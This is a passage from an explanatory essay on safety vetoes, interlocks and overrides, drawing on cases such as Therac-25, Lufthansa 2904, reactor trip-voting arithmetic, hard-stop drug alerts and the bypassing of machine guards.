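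The results were better when the second check was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses (interval 5% to 46%). Perhaps nurses who ask for help when something worries them get a more attentive check than nurses who follow a routine. Or the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful anyway, which an observational study cannot fully rule out. The checks also took a lot of time, averaging 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

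At Delta One, the commander read out each character of the code and the deputy verified and repeated it. A deputy who hears "Bravo" before looking at the letter is primed to see a B. If the officers decoded the message separately and then compared answers, each would be less likely to repeat the other's mistake. Even if the deputy's check were not useful, the second key would be, because one person still could not turn both keys.

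### The story of submarine B-59

The best-known story of one person blocking a nuclear attack comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, US Navy crews dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to fire it, but the rules required three officers to agree, and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. If this account is true, B-59 is an example of joint consent, and Arkhipov's veto may have prevented a nuclear war.

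The evidence does not fully support this story. Much of it comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, whose recollections appeared in a Russian book by Alexander Mozgovoi in 2002, forty years after the event. Orlov recalled that Savitsky thought war might already have started and ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He said Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface, but he did not describe a vote.

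In *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), Svetlana Savranskaya found that the submariners' recollections conflicted. Some veterans doubted Orlov's account, and the veterans disagreed about what authority the captains had to use their nuclear torpedoes. In 1997, Arkhipov himself emphasized a different moment, when American aircraft flew low over the surfaced submarine and fired nearby.

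The recollections support the claim that the situation was dangerous, and make it plausible that Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky, the captain. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and held the same rank as Savitsky, so Savitsky would have taken his opinion seriously. But the recollections do not establish that Savitsky needed his consent to fire the torpedo. If he did not, Arkhipov could only advise him, and the torpedo was not fired because Savitsky took that advice.

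## Interlocks and automatic shutdowns

The door switch in a microwave oven is an interlock, a device or rule that prevents an action unless a stated condition is met. The oven will not run while the door is open. Closing the door does not start it, because the cook still has to press the start button. The switch therefore works as a one-sided veto, like that of the dean who can block a drug trial but not approve one. If someone opens the door while the oven is running, the switch cuts the power. Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a trip.

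Somebody has to decide in advance which condition the device will test. The device then applies that test every time, including in situations its designers never thought of.

### How a machine stops a process

A household gas boiler contains most of the parts of an industrial shutdown system. Its controller opens the gas valve only if a sensor shows that the fan is moving air through the flue. A spring pushes the valve shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut or a broken wire stops the gas. If the flame goes out, the controller cuts the current, because unburnt gas could collect and explode. After several failed attempts to light, the boiler stays off until a person presses the reset button.

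This last feature is called latching, and it makes the trip a veto instead of a delay. A boiler that kept trying to light a blocked burner would release a little more gas each time. On factory machines, resetting is also separate from starting. Twisting an emergency stop button to release it only allows the machine to be restarted, and somebody must then push the start button. Otherwise, a worker who released the emergency stop could start a press while a colleague was still reaching into it.

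A reactor protection system works in much the same way. Sensors measure the strength of the chain reaction, the pressure of the coolant and other conditions in the reactor. In a typical pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the measurements pass their limits, circuit breakers cut the current to the magnets and the rods fall in, which ends the chain reaction within seconds. The breakers stay open until an operator closes them.

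The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires protection systems to fail into a safe state, or another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable, if they lose power or become disconnected. It also requires designers to separate the protection system from the control system, which runs the reactor from minute to minute. If both relied on one pressure sensor that had stuck at a normal reading, the control system might let the pressure climb, and the protection system would not detect it.

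Automated railways make the same separation. Automatic train operation accelerates the train, lets it coast and brakes it for stations. Automatic train protection calculates the highest speed at which the train could still stop before the end of the clear track ahead. It applies the brakes if the train exceeds that speed, whether a computer or a person is driving, but it cannot make the train move.

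Separating the protection system from the driving software lets engineers concentrate their most demanding checks on the protection system, which is smaller. An error in the driving software can make a train late or make it overshoot a platform, but it should not cause a collision with the train in front as long as the protection system works. The operator can rewrite the driving software to save electricity without having to prove again that every possible version is safe.

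### The arithmetic of voting

Like any veto holder, a trip system can err by shutting down a process that was running safely (a false trip) or by letting a dangerous one continue (a failure on demand). The fault behind a failure on demand is harder to discover in advance, because a stuck pressure sensor looks the same as a working one while the pressure is normal. Technicians find the fault only when they test the sensor or when an emergency occurs.

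Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, derives the usual formulas for the chance of such a failure. They use λ, the rate at which one channel (a sensor and its wiring) develops hidden dangerous faults, and τ, the time between tests. In her example, λ is one per million hours and τ is a year, or 8,760 hours, so λτ is 0.00876. If the channel passed its last test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when λt is small. This chance rises from zero just after a test to about λτ just before the next, so it averages about λτ/2, or 0.0044. A plant with one channel would therefore miss about one emergency in 230.

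Suppose the plant has two independent channels, and either can trip it. A dangerous process continues only if both have failed. The chance of that is (λt)², and its average over the year is (λτ)²/3, or 0.000026. Squaring the average for one channel, 0.0044, gives 0.000019, which is too low because technicians test both channels on the same day, so each channel's chance of having failed peaks at the same time of year.

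When two of three channels must agree to trip the plant, the system fails once any two have failed. Each of the three possible pairs adds (λτ)²/3 to the probability that the plant won't shut down in an emergency. The total is (λτ)², or 0.000077, which is three times the figure for two channels when either can trip the plant, despite the additional sensor.

A backup that can stop a process on its own makes emergency shutdown more reliable, but it also causes more false trips. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) illustrates this conflict with two safety valves, one after the other on the same pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the second can stop it in an emergency if the first fails to close. But either valve can also close by mistake, so adding the second doubles the number of false trips.

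Let s be the rate at which one channel gives false alarms and r the time technicians take to repair it. A single channel causes false trips at rate s, and two channels that can each trip the plant cause them at rate 2s. If two of three channels must agree, a false trip requires a second channel to give a false alarm before the first is repaired. The first false alarm occurs at rate 3s, and the probability that one of the other two channels gives another before the repair is about 2sr, so the rate of false trips is about 6s²r. If there are only two channels and both must agree, the rate is about 2s²r.

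The table uses Lundteigen's figures for hidden faults. Its values for false alarms, one per channel every 100,000 hours with a repair time of 24 hours, are illustrative. The columns headed "5% shared" show the results if 5% of the failures of each kind have a cause that affects all the channels at once.

| Channels needed to trip the plant | Chance of failing on demand, independent | Chance of failing on demand, 5% shared | Average time between false trips, independent | Average time between false trips, 5% shared |
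|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 11 years | 11 years |
| Either of two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 6 years | 6 years |
| Two of three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 7,900 years | 220 years |
| Both of two | 0.0088 | 0.0088 | 24,000 years | 230 years |

Giving every sensor its own veto catches the most emergencies but also causes the most false trips. Requiring both of two sensors to agree causes the fewest false trips but misses the most emergencies, twice as many as a single sensor. Requiring two of three sensors to agree does far better than a single sensor on both measures, as a majority of three did in the earlier comparison of committees. Many reactors require two of four, so that technicians can take one channel out of service for testing and the remaining three still decide by majority.

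False trips can also be dangerous. Ye warns that they lead operators to distrust and bypass the system, and that each restart is another chance for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, add that sudden shutdowns stress equipment. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* points out that circuits that trip when they lose power make the problem worse, because a blown fuse can stop a healthy plant.

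### When the channels fail together

The figures in the table that assume independent failures are too optimistic. One cause can make several checks fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Three sensors of the same model may share a design fault, and a technician who calibrates one wrongly will probably do the same to the others.

The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures disables all of them. Such a failure has the same effect as a failure in a single-channel system, so it adds βλτ/2 to the chance of failing on demand. If β is 5%, this adds about 0.00022, which is 90% of the total for two channels when either can trip, and 76% for two out of three. With these shared failures included, adding a second channel with an independent veto makes the system about 18 times more reliable than a single channel, rather than 171 times.

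Shared causes also narrow the gap in reliability between the two designs. With them included, two out of three is only about 20% more likely to fail than either of two, rather than three times as likely. This strengthens the case for two out of three, which still has far fewer false trips. The exact difference depends on how shared causes are modelled. The formulas in the main international standard for electronic safety systems, set out in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), use the same common-cause term for both designs. Groot's *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (2025) doubles that term for two out of three because a shared cause can disable more combinations of channels. That would raise the design's chance of failure from 0.00029 to about 0.0005.

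Even a β of 5% may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. The installations varied a lot, and some had no common-cause failures in certain equipment. For pressure sensors and similar instruments, the suggested value was 15%. At that value, a shutdown that either of two sensors can trigger has a 0.00068 chance of failing on demand, and one that needs two out of three has a 0.00071 chance, so the two designs are almost equally reliable.

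Adding a fourth identical sensor does almost nothing to prevent failures that share a cause. Using different kinds of channels helps more, for example measuring temperature as well as pressure, or using sensors that work on different physical principles. The NRC requires this diversity in reactor protection systems as far as practical.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, so a patient could receive a huge overdose if the beam fired at full strength without the target in place. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases of massive overdose between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

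The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software mainly to make the machines more convenient to operate. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer removed many of the hardware interlocks and used software for safety checks instead, as Computing Cases' *System Safety* explains. The same software then controlled both setting up the beam and blocking it.

In the last of the accidents, the software was supposed to check the position of the equipment in the beam's path, but it skipped the check whenever a certain counter was at zero. Each pass through the set-up routine added one to the counter, which could hold only 256 values and so returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the set button at that moment, the beam could come on with the equipment in the wrong place. The interlock worked nearly every time, so the fault was hard to notice in ordinary use.

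The Therac-20 had one of the software faults that caused the Therac-25 overdoses. On the Therac-20, the fault blew fuses but did not harm patients, because independent hardware stopped the beam. The manufacturer had removed that protection from the Therac-25 without knowing how often it had been needed.

In February 1987, the manufacturer announced that it would correct the software and add several hardware protections. One was a circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation, whatever the cause, and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner point out that it would protect patients against a wide range of software errors and hardware failures, including ones nobody had found yet.

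Leveson returned to the subject about thirty years later in *The Therac-25*, warning that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls those too. An engineer who counts such a backup as a separate channel makes the same mistake as one who assumes that β is zero.

### Ending a rocket's flight

After liftoff, a range safety officer can end a rocket's flight but cannot help it reach orbit. The officer's job is to stop a stray rocket before it endangers people on the ground.

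Rocket Lab launched its first Electron, a small rocket for carrying satellites, from New Zealand on 25 May 2017. Four minutes after lift-off, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017), safety officials followed their standard procedure and terminated the flight, which on this rocket meant shutting down the engines. The Electron was 224 kilometres up and, by Rocket Lab's account, on course for orbit.

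A contractor had failed to switch on forward error correction in the equipment that turned radio signals into data. Forward error correction adds extra information to a signal so that the receiver can repair garbled parts. SpaceTech Asia reported that Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box". Clark's *Rocket Lab finishes test flight inquiry, plans second launch later this year* (2017) describes the fault as a software programming error that led a safety officer to send the command too early. The finding that the rocket was healthy came from Rocket Lab's own review, although the Federal Aviation Administration, which licensed the launch, oversaw the investigation, as SpaceNews noted.

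The termination was a false veto, but the rule behind it was reasonable. Without data, the officer could not tell whether the rocket was on course or heading for a town, and there was no time to investigate. Shutting down the engines meant the company lost a test flight, but waiting could have killed people if the rocket had gone off course. Under the procedure, missing data counted as a sign of danger, just as a broken wire makes the boiler's valve shut off the gas.

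Launch companies have been moving the decision to end a flight from the ground to the rocket. In autonomous flight termination, onboard computers work out the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, then compare it with limits that safety staff loaded before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the computers end the flight without waiting for a command. SpaceX used such a system for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017, and Rocket Lab adopted one for the Electron in December 2019.

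A badly configured ground receiver cannot end a flight that is under autonomous control. But safety staff still have to decide what the computers should do if the navigation data fail, and nobody can correct a mistake in the limits after lift-off. A person could in principle question a suspicious alarm, but in 2017 the officer had only seconds to follow a procedure, so having a person there did not save the Electron.

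### When stopping is dangerous

Shutting down a boiler is usually safe, though it leaves the house cold. Shutting down a nuclear reactor is not enough to make it safe, because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. When the earthquake struck Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors at the Daiichi plant shut down automatically, as designed. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted. Control rods that drop into the core need no electricity, but most cooling pumps do, so engineers cannot make those pumps safe simply by letting them stop when the power fails.

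Passengers on a train can pull an emergency brake but cannot make the train move. This is usually sensible, but stopping during a fire in a long tunnel could trap people in the smoke. Some German trains therefore let the driver override the brake and continue to a place where people can get out.

A fighter jet in a dive can't stop, so the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) changes its course instead. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, it first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, perhaps because the forces of a tight turn have made them black out, it rolls the aircraft upright and begins a steep climb at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the system.

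Auto GCAS has more than a veto, since it can block a crash only by steering the aircraft away. Its designers limited this power with three ranked requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose or in close formation, and a needless climb could send one aircraft into another. Auto GCAS therefore does not take over until a crash is nearly certain, when almost any pilot would want help.

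The record so far is good. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Both counts of saves come from organizations with an interest in the system's success, and they do not measure how often it took over needlessly.

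### Lufthansa 2904

The interlocks on an Airbus A320 once prevented a crew from braking when braking was the safe choice. After landing, an A320 slows with wheel brakes, thrust reversers and spoilers. The reversers redirect engine air forwards, and the spoilers, panels on the wings, reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using reversers or spoilers at the wrong moment in flight can be catastrophic. In 1991, a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed, and all 223 people aboard died.

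The A320 therefore locked both devices until its sensors showed that it had landed. According to the official Polish accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), the reversers would open only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. The spoilers would rise under the same condition, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots. The brakes had a separate condition, which also depended on wheel speed.

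On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. Warned of wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), the crew had added about 20 knots to their normal approach speed. They expected a headwind but met a strong tailwind, so they crossed the runway threshold much too fast. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the runway. The pilot tried to brake, but nothing happened, and he asked his colleague for help.

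The left shock absorber did not compress until nine seconds after the first touchdown, when the aircraft had only 1,275 metres of runway left. The spoilers and reversers began to work then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, used calculations to explain why the sensors took so long. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, but at 149 knots its wings still supported roughly 49.5 tonnes. That left about 9 tonnes on the wheels, when compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6. The tyres were also sliding on a film of water, so the wheels turned too slowly to release the spoilers. Raising the spoilers would have removed most of the lift and pushed the wheels down, but the spoilers stayed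 locked until the wheels were already carrying the weight.

The crew could not override the lock on the spoilers or the reversers. An interlock is safe only if the state it preserves is safe. Keeping these devices shut was safe in flight, but the lock continued to keep them shut after landing, which was dangerous at high speed on a wet runway.

The mistake was in the chosen condition, which equated being on the ground with having enough weight on both legs. More sensors would not have helped, because the left shock absorber was not compressed and ten working sensors would have correctly shown that. Leveson and Turner had observed a few months earlier that most accidents involving computers come from errors of this kind in the requirements, which made the coding errors in the Therac-25 unusual.

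The Polish investigators still put the crew's decisions first. They noted that the pilots could have abandoned the landing, and listed the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual as factors that affected what the crew did. Höhl and Ladkin later reanalysed the causes, and the University of Bielefeld says their work exposed fundamental factors that the report had mentioned but left out of its list of causes.

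Leyman, who had once been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, thought it pointless to choose a single cause. He estimated, partly from guesses about the aircraft's aerodynamics, that it would have stopped 2,745 metres from the threshold if the braking devices had worked without delay, barely within the runway's length of about 2,800 metres. If the crew had kept within Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind, it would have stopped at about 2,225 metres, because a slower aircraft would have settled onto its wheels and released the locks. If the tyres had not slid, it would have stopped at about 2,350 metres.

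An override would have let the pilots brake at Warsaw, but it would also have let a mistaken pilot open the reversers in flight. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Airbus had made a more limited change to the logic. The new logic removed part of the lift immediately at touchdown, which would help the wheels settle, but the aircraft could still take off again safely if the pilots abandoned the landing.

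## Lifting, overriding and defeating a veto

A block may end because the condition behind it clears, the veto holder withdraws it, someone with authority overrides it, or the people it hinders defeat the mechanism. Most vetoes can end in more than one of these ways, but the pilots at Warsaw could only wait for the wheels to settle and release the lock on their spoilers.

### How a block ends

When a worker closes the guard on a press, the condition that triggered the interlock clears and the press can run again, though after a trip someone may first have to reset it by hand. Lifting the veto this way doesn't reduce safety as long as the danger has also gone.

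A veto holder who withdraws a block has usually learned something new. For example, a dean who stopped a drug trial might lift the objection once the investigators show that the high dose is safe. Letting the dean withdraw the veto is an easy way to correct a mistaken one, since the dean already knows what the objection was, but it also gives investigators a reason to keep pressing a dean who was right.

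Lifting the objection returns the trial to where it stood before, without approving it. The trial can start if the board has approved it, but not if the board has refused it or never voted. Without a board, lifting the objection would be enough to start the trial, so the dean would in effect have the power to approve it. A dean could also object to every trial on arrival and then lift the objection for a chosen few. That would turn the veto into joint consent, but trials would still need the board's approval to start.

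An override removes a block without needing the veto holder's agreement. Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Overrides correct false vetoes when the veto holder won't admit the mistake, but how much of the veto's value remains depends on how well the people overriding it can tell a false veto from a sound one.

An operator who tapes down the switch on a guard door ends the block without anyone having decided that the block was wrong. The tape is still there for the next job, when the guard may be needed, and the next operator may trust a guard that no longer works. Of the four, this does the most damage to the veto because it removes the protection from every later case, possibly without anyone knowing.

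### A drug alert that was hard to override

In 2010, Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues published a randomized trial, run at two Philadelphia hospitals, that tested what happens when an override takes effort. They studied an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

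Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, explains that a soft stop only issues a warning, while a hard stop blocks the order. The researchers built a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient workaround. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could either enter that the antibiotic was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or bypass the computer by phoning the pharmacist.

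The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to either the new alert or the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn of the danger. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

Clinicians who received the new hard-stop alert gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio for reordering the drug was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). If clinicians facing the hard stop had reordered at the control group's rate, they would have done so about 168 times instead of 83.

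But four patients in the hard-stop group had to wait for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacist. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed, but the university's review board ended the trial after six months.

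The same board had at first rejected the trial for the opposite reason. It thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The board let the trial go ahead only on the condition that the researchers monitor it and stop early if patients were being harmed.

The alert prevented roughly 85 orders and caused four delays, but preventing an order did not always prevent harm, because most patients who take both drugs will not have a serious bleed. Some patients also need both. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who wrote an editorial on the trial, thought the patients who waited for the antibiotic faced a greater risk from the delay than from the combination. The trial's measure of success also overstates the alert's benefit, because a doctor who meant to phone the pharmacist but forgot would count as having given the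 desired response. The alert stopped many more orders, but the trial leaves unclear how many of them should have been stopped.

The hospitals abandoned the alert and kept the pharmacist's phone call, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs. Strom said this was sometimes right, for instance for people with HIV.

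### How often clinicians override ordinary alerts

Most drug alerts are much easier to override, and clinicians usually override them. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction warnings and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the warnings (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Their review is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%. Results varied widely between the studies in both reviews, so neither figure is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital. The control group in Philadelphia reordered after 86.5% of its alerts, close to the rates in these reviews, even though a pharmacist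 was making the case by phone.

A high override rate does not prove that alerts are useless. Suppose a hospital's computer issues 1,000 alerts, 50 of which concern a real danger, and doctors override 900. If the doctors read each alert carefully, they may heed all 50 important ones. If they dismiss alerts out of habit, regardless of content, they will override about 45 of the 50. The override rate is 90% in both cases, but the alerts work as a safeguard only in the first.

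Researchers seldom measure the difference. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported how often clinicians overrode alerts inappropriately. In the studies O'Sullivan and her colleagues collected, this share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. To tell whether clinicians have stopped paying attention, Ray and colleagues suggest looking instead for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

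Even alerts that doctors mostly override can improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covered 69 studies, and almost all reported a benefit to prescribing. It may help that some alerts depend on facts about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* looked at warnings about common painkillers for people whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who already had such a painkiller on record and 4% for other patients. The clinicians were evidently responding to something about the patient, although a previous prescription does not prove that the drug is safe.

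### Why operators defeat machine guards

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied defeated safeguards in metalworking for HVBG, the federation of German industrial accident insurers. They asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, to estimate the share of safeguards that workers had bypassed, permanently or temporarily. The average answer was nearly 37%. This figure reflects opinions, although KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents it as a finding of the study. Safety specialists who worked inside the firms estimated just under a third.

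The researchers also collected details of 202 cases in which inspectors had found a bypassed safeguard or workers had pointed one out. This method favours bypasses that are easy to see, but it let the researchers ask operators for their reasons. About a quarter said the bypass made the work faster or more productive. Others wanted to see what the machine was doing, clear faults or set up the next job more quickly. More than 9% said they could not do the work without the bypass.

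Some of them were probably right, because roughly 30% to 40% of the machines on which workers had bypassed a safeguard for setting up or automatic running offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise blames most bypassing on flaws in how designers planned the machine's protection. The machines' age was not the explanation, since 58% dated from 1995 or later.

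Bypassing a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and in 90% of cases workers could restore it quickly. But when they had bypassed a safeguard for a special task, they left it bypassed for normal running in 69% of cases. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. About 5% of the operators did not know that the safeguard on their machine was bypassed.

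A later survey by the German accident insurers, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gathered answers from 839 people, mostly safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 37%, which was for safeguards in metalworking rather than machines across many industries. The fall may still be real, and 57% of respondents thought bypassing had declined over the previous decade. Respondents most often named finding and clearing faults as an occasion for bypassing (63%), followed by setting up (52%) and repairs (51%).

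Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had known about a bypass. In firms where this had happened, they estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines, against 22.9% in other firms. Accidents caused by a bypass had occurred in 36.8% of these firms, against 17.9% of the others. Managers who look away may well cause some of this, though a safety specialist who hears about everything in a factory will also report more bypasses, more accidents and more superiors who knew.

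### Designing an override

These surveys give a reason to provide an official override even for a good safeguard. A machinist who has to watch the cutting tool while setting it up will probably defeat a guard that blocks the view. Some operators in the HVBG study asked for an extra operating mode for such work. The designer can limit the machine's speed in an official mode and decide who may use that mode, but has no such control when an operator defeats the guard with tape.

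A simple control is to log each override and its reason. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined such records at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given in a third of cases, was "Will Monitor as Recommended". This records only the doctor's plan, so someone would have to check the patient's later blood tests to learn whether the monitoring took place. The log is still useful for finding bad alerts. If doctors override the same warning hundreds of times and no patient is harmed, the hospital should probably remove it.

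When an override needs a second signature, the user and someone else must both consent to it. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts a block as a hard stop even if a third party can override it. In Philadelphia the pharmacist could override the block, but the clinician had to remember to phone. If the computer had notified the pharmacist as soon as it blocked the order, a distracted doctor would have been less likely to leave a patient waiting for days. The second person also has to judge the case independently, which the nurses who double-checked children's medicines hardly ever did.

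A time limit on an override deals with bypasses that people forget to remove. If a machinist bypasses a guard for a 20-minute job on Monday morning and leaves it bypassed for a 40-hour week, the guard is out of action for 120 times as long as the job required. An override that expired automatically after half an hour would prevent nearly all of this exposure. Putting a time limit on the block itself is riskier. If nobody responds before the block lapses, the action goes ahead by default. Passing the unanswered case to another person avoids this.

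Who hears an appeal also matters. A production manager who must deliver 500 parts by Friday has a reason to find the guard unnecessary, and 14% of the operators in the HVBG study said their firm expected them to bypass safeguards. Someone outside the project has less to gain from an override, but will need time to understand the case. A refused drug trial can usually wait that long. In an emergency, such as a patient with a dangerous infection, it is better to allow the override at once and review it afterwards, as the FDA does for an institution's first emergency use of an experimental product.

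### Does an easy override empty the veto?

One might object that, in all these designs, people will also use an override against sound vetoes if it is easy enough to use against false ones, and that making it hard enough to prevent this will leave the false vetoes in place.

The earlier example of a dean who blocks six harmful trials and nine good ones shows when this is right. Suppose an appeal body reverses two-thirds of the dean's refusals at random, so that four harmful trials and six good ones go ahead. This helps only if the harm from a harmful trial is less than one and a half times the benefit of a good one, and in that case the dean's veto was not worth having. So whenever a veto is worth having, overriding it at random makes things worse.

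Now suppose the appeal body reads the files and restores the same six good trials but only one harmful one. The override is then worthwhile unless a harmful trial does more than six times as much harm as a good trial does good. Appealing is no harder than before, but the body now judges the trials better.

An override can be easier in some cases than in others, though the objection assumes otherwise. Doctors could quickly override the Philadelphia alert for patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent one kind of pneumonia. For everyone else, they had to phone someone, which took longer. A doctor could have lied to avoid the call, but an honest doctor whose patient qualified didn't need to make it. Designers can add more exceptions of this kind as they learn which blocks are usually mistaken.

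The objection is much stronger when the person who wants to go ahead also decides whether the danger is real. The machine operators thought their bypasses far less dangerous than the inspectors did. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked a thousand times without an accident comes to believe that accidents never happen. That operator will see no more reason than usual to use the guard on the day it would have saved a hand. A log or a time limit helps a little, but someone else needs to judge the danger.

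Sometimes there should be no override. Strom thought hospitals should use hard alerts very sparingly, for cases such as a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. If almost every order that an alert blocks is a mistake, an override would rarely correct a false veto and would mostly let mistakes through.

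## Safety officers who can stop work

A machinist in a hurry is a poor judge of whether a machine guard is necessary, so many organizations leave that decision to somebody who does not have to finish the job. In the US, hospitals that treat patients with radioactive materials must appoint a radiation safety officer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations, and verify that the corrections were made.

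The officer can stop some work that he or she cannot approve. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program* (2011) requires the hospital's management to approve each physicist, pharmacist or doctor who is to work as an authorized user of the materials. The officer can stop a new physicist's work once it becomes unsafe, but cannot authorize a physicist to start, even one the officer thinks is excellent. The officer's job goes beyond stopping work, because he or she also agrees in writing to be responsible for implementing the radiation protection programme.

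Nuclear plants have quality assurance staff, who check that others have done safety-related work correctly. The NRC requires these staff to have the freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that somebody carries them out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". That passage does not mention stopping work, so an inspector who finds a cracked weld may be fully independent and still need somebody else to halt the job.

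### What makes an officer independent

Suppose a radiation safety officer finds contamination in a treatment room, and closing the room would cancel twelve appointments. If the officer reports to the head of the department, the officer has to overrule their own boss to close it. A separate reporting line avoids this, but the department might still pay for the officer's equipment and could cut that budget next year, or the officer may hope for a promotion that the department head controls.

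The officer also needs to see the measurements and have time to study them before the first patient arrives. Otherwise, the officer may not realize that the room should be closed. An officer who does realize it may still not dare to close the room if they depend on the department for orders, money or promotion.

The radiation rule mentions time, resources and "organizational freedom", which cover most of this list. But a hospital has to work out for itself what organizational freedom means for the officer's pay and career.

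### The loss of Columbia

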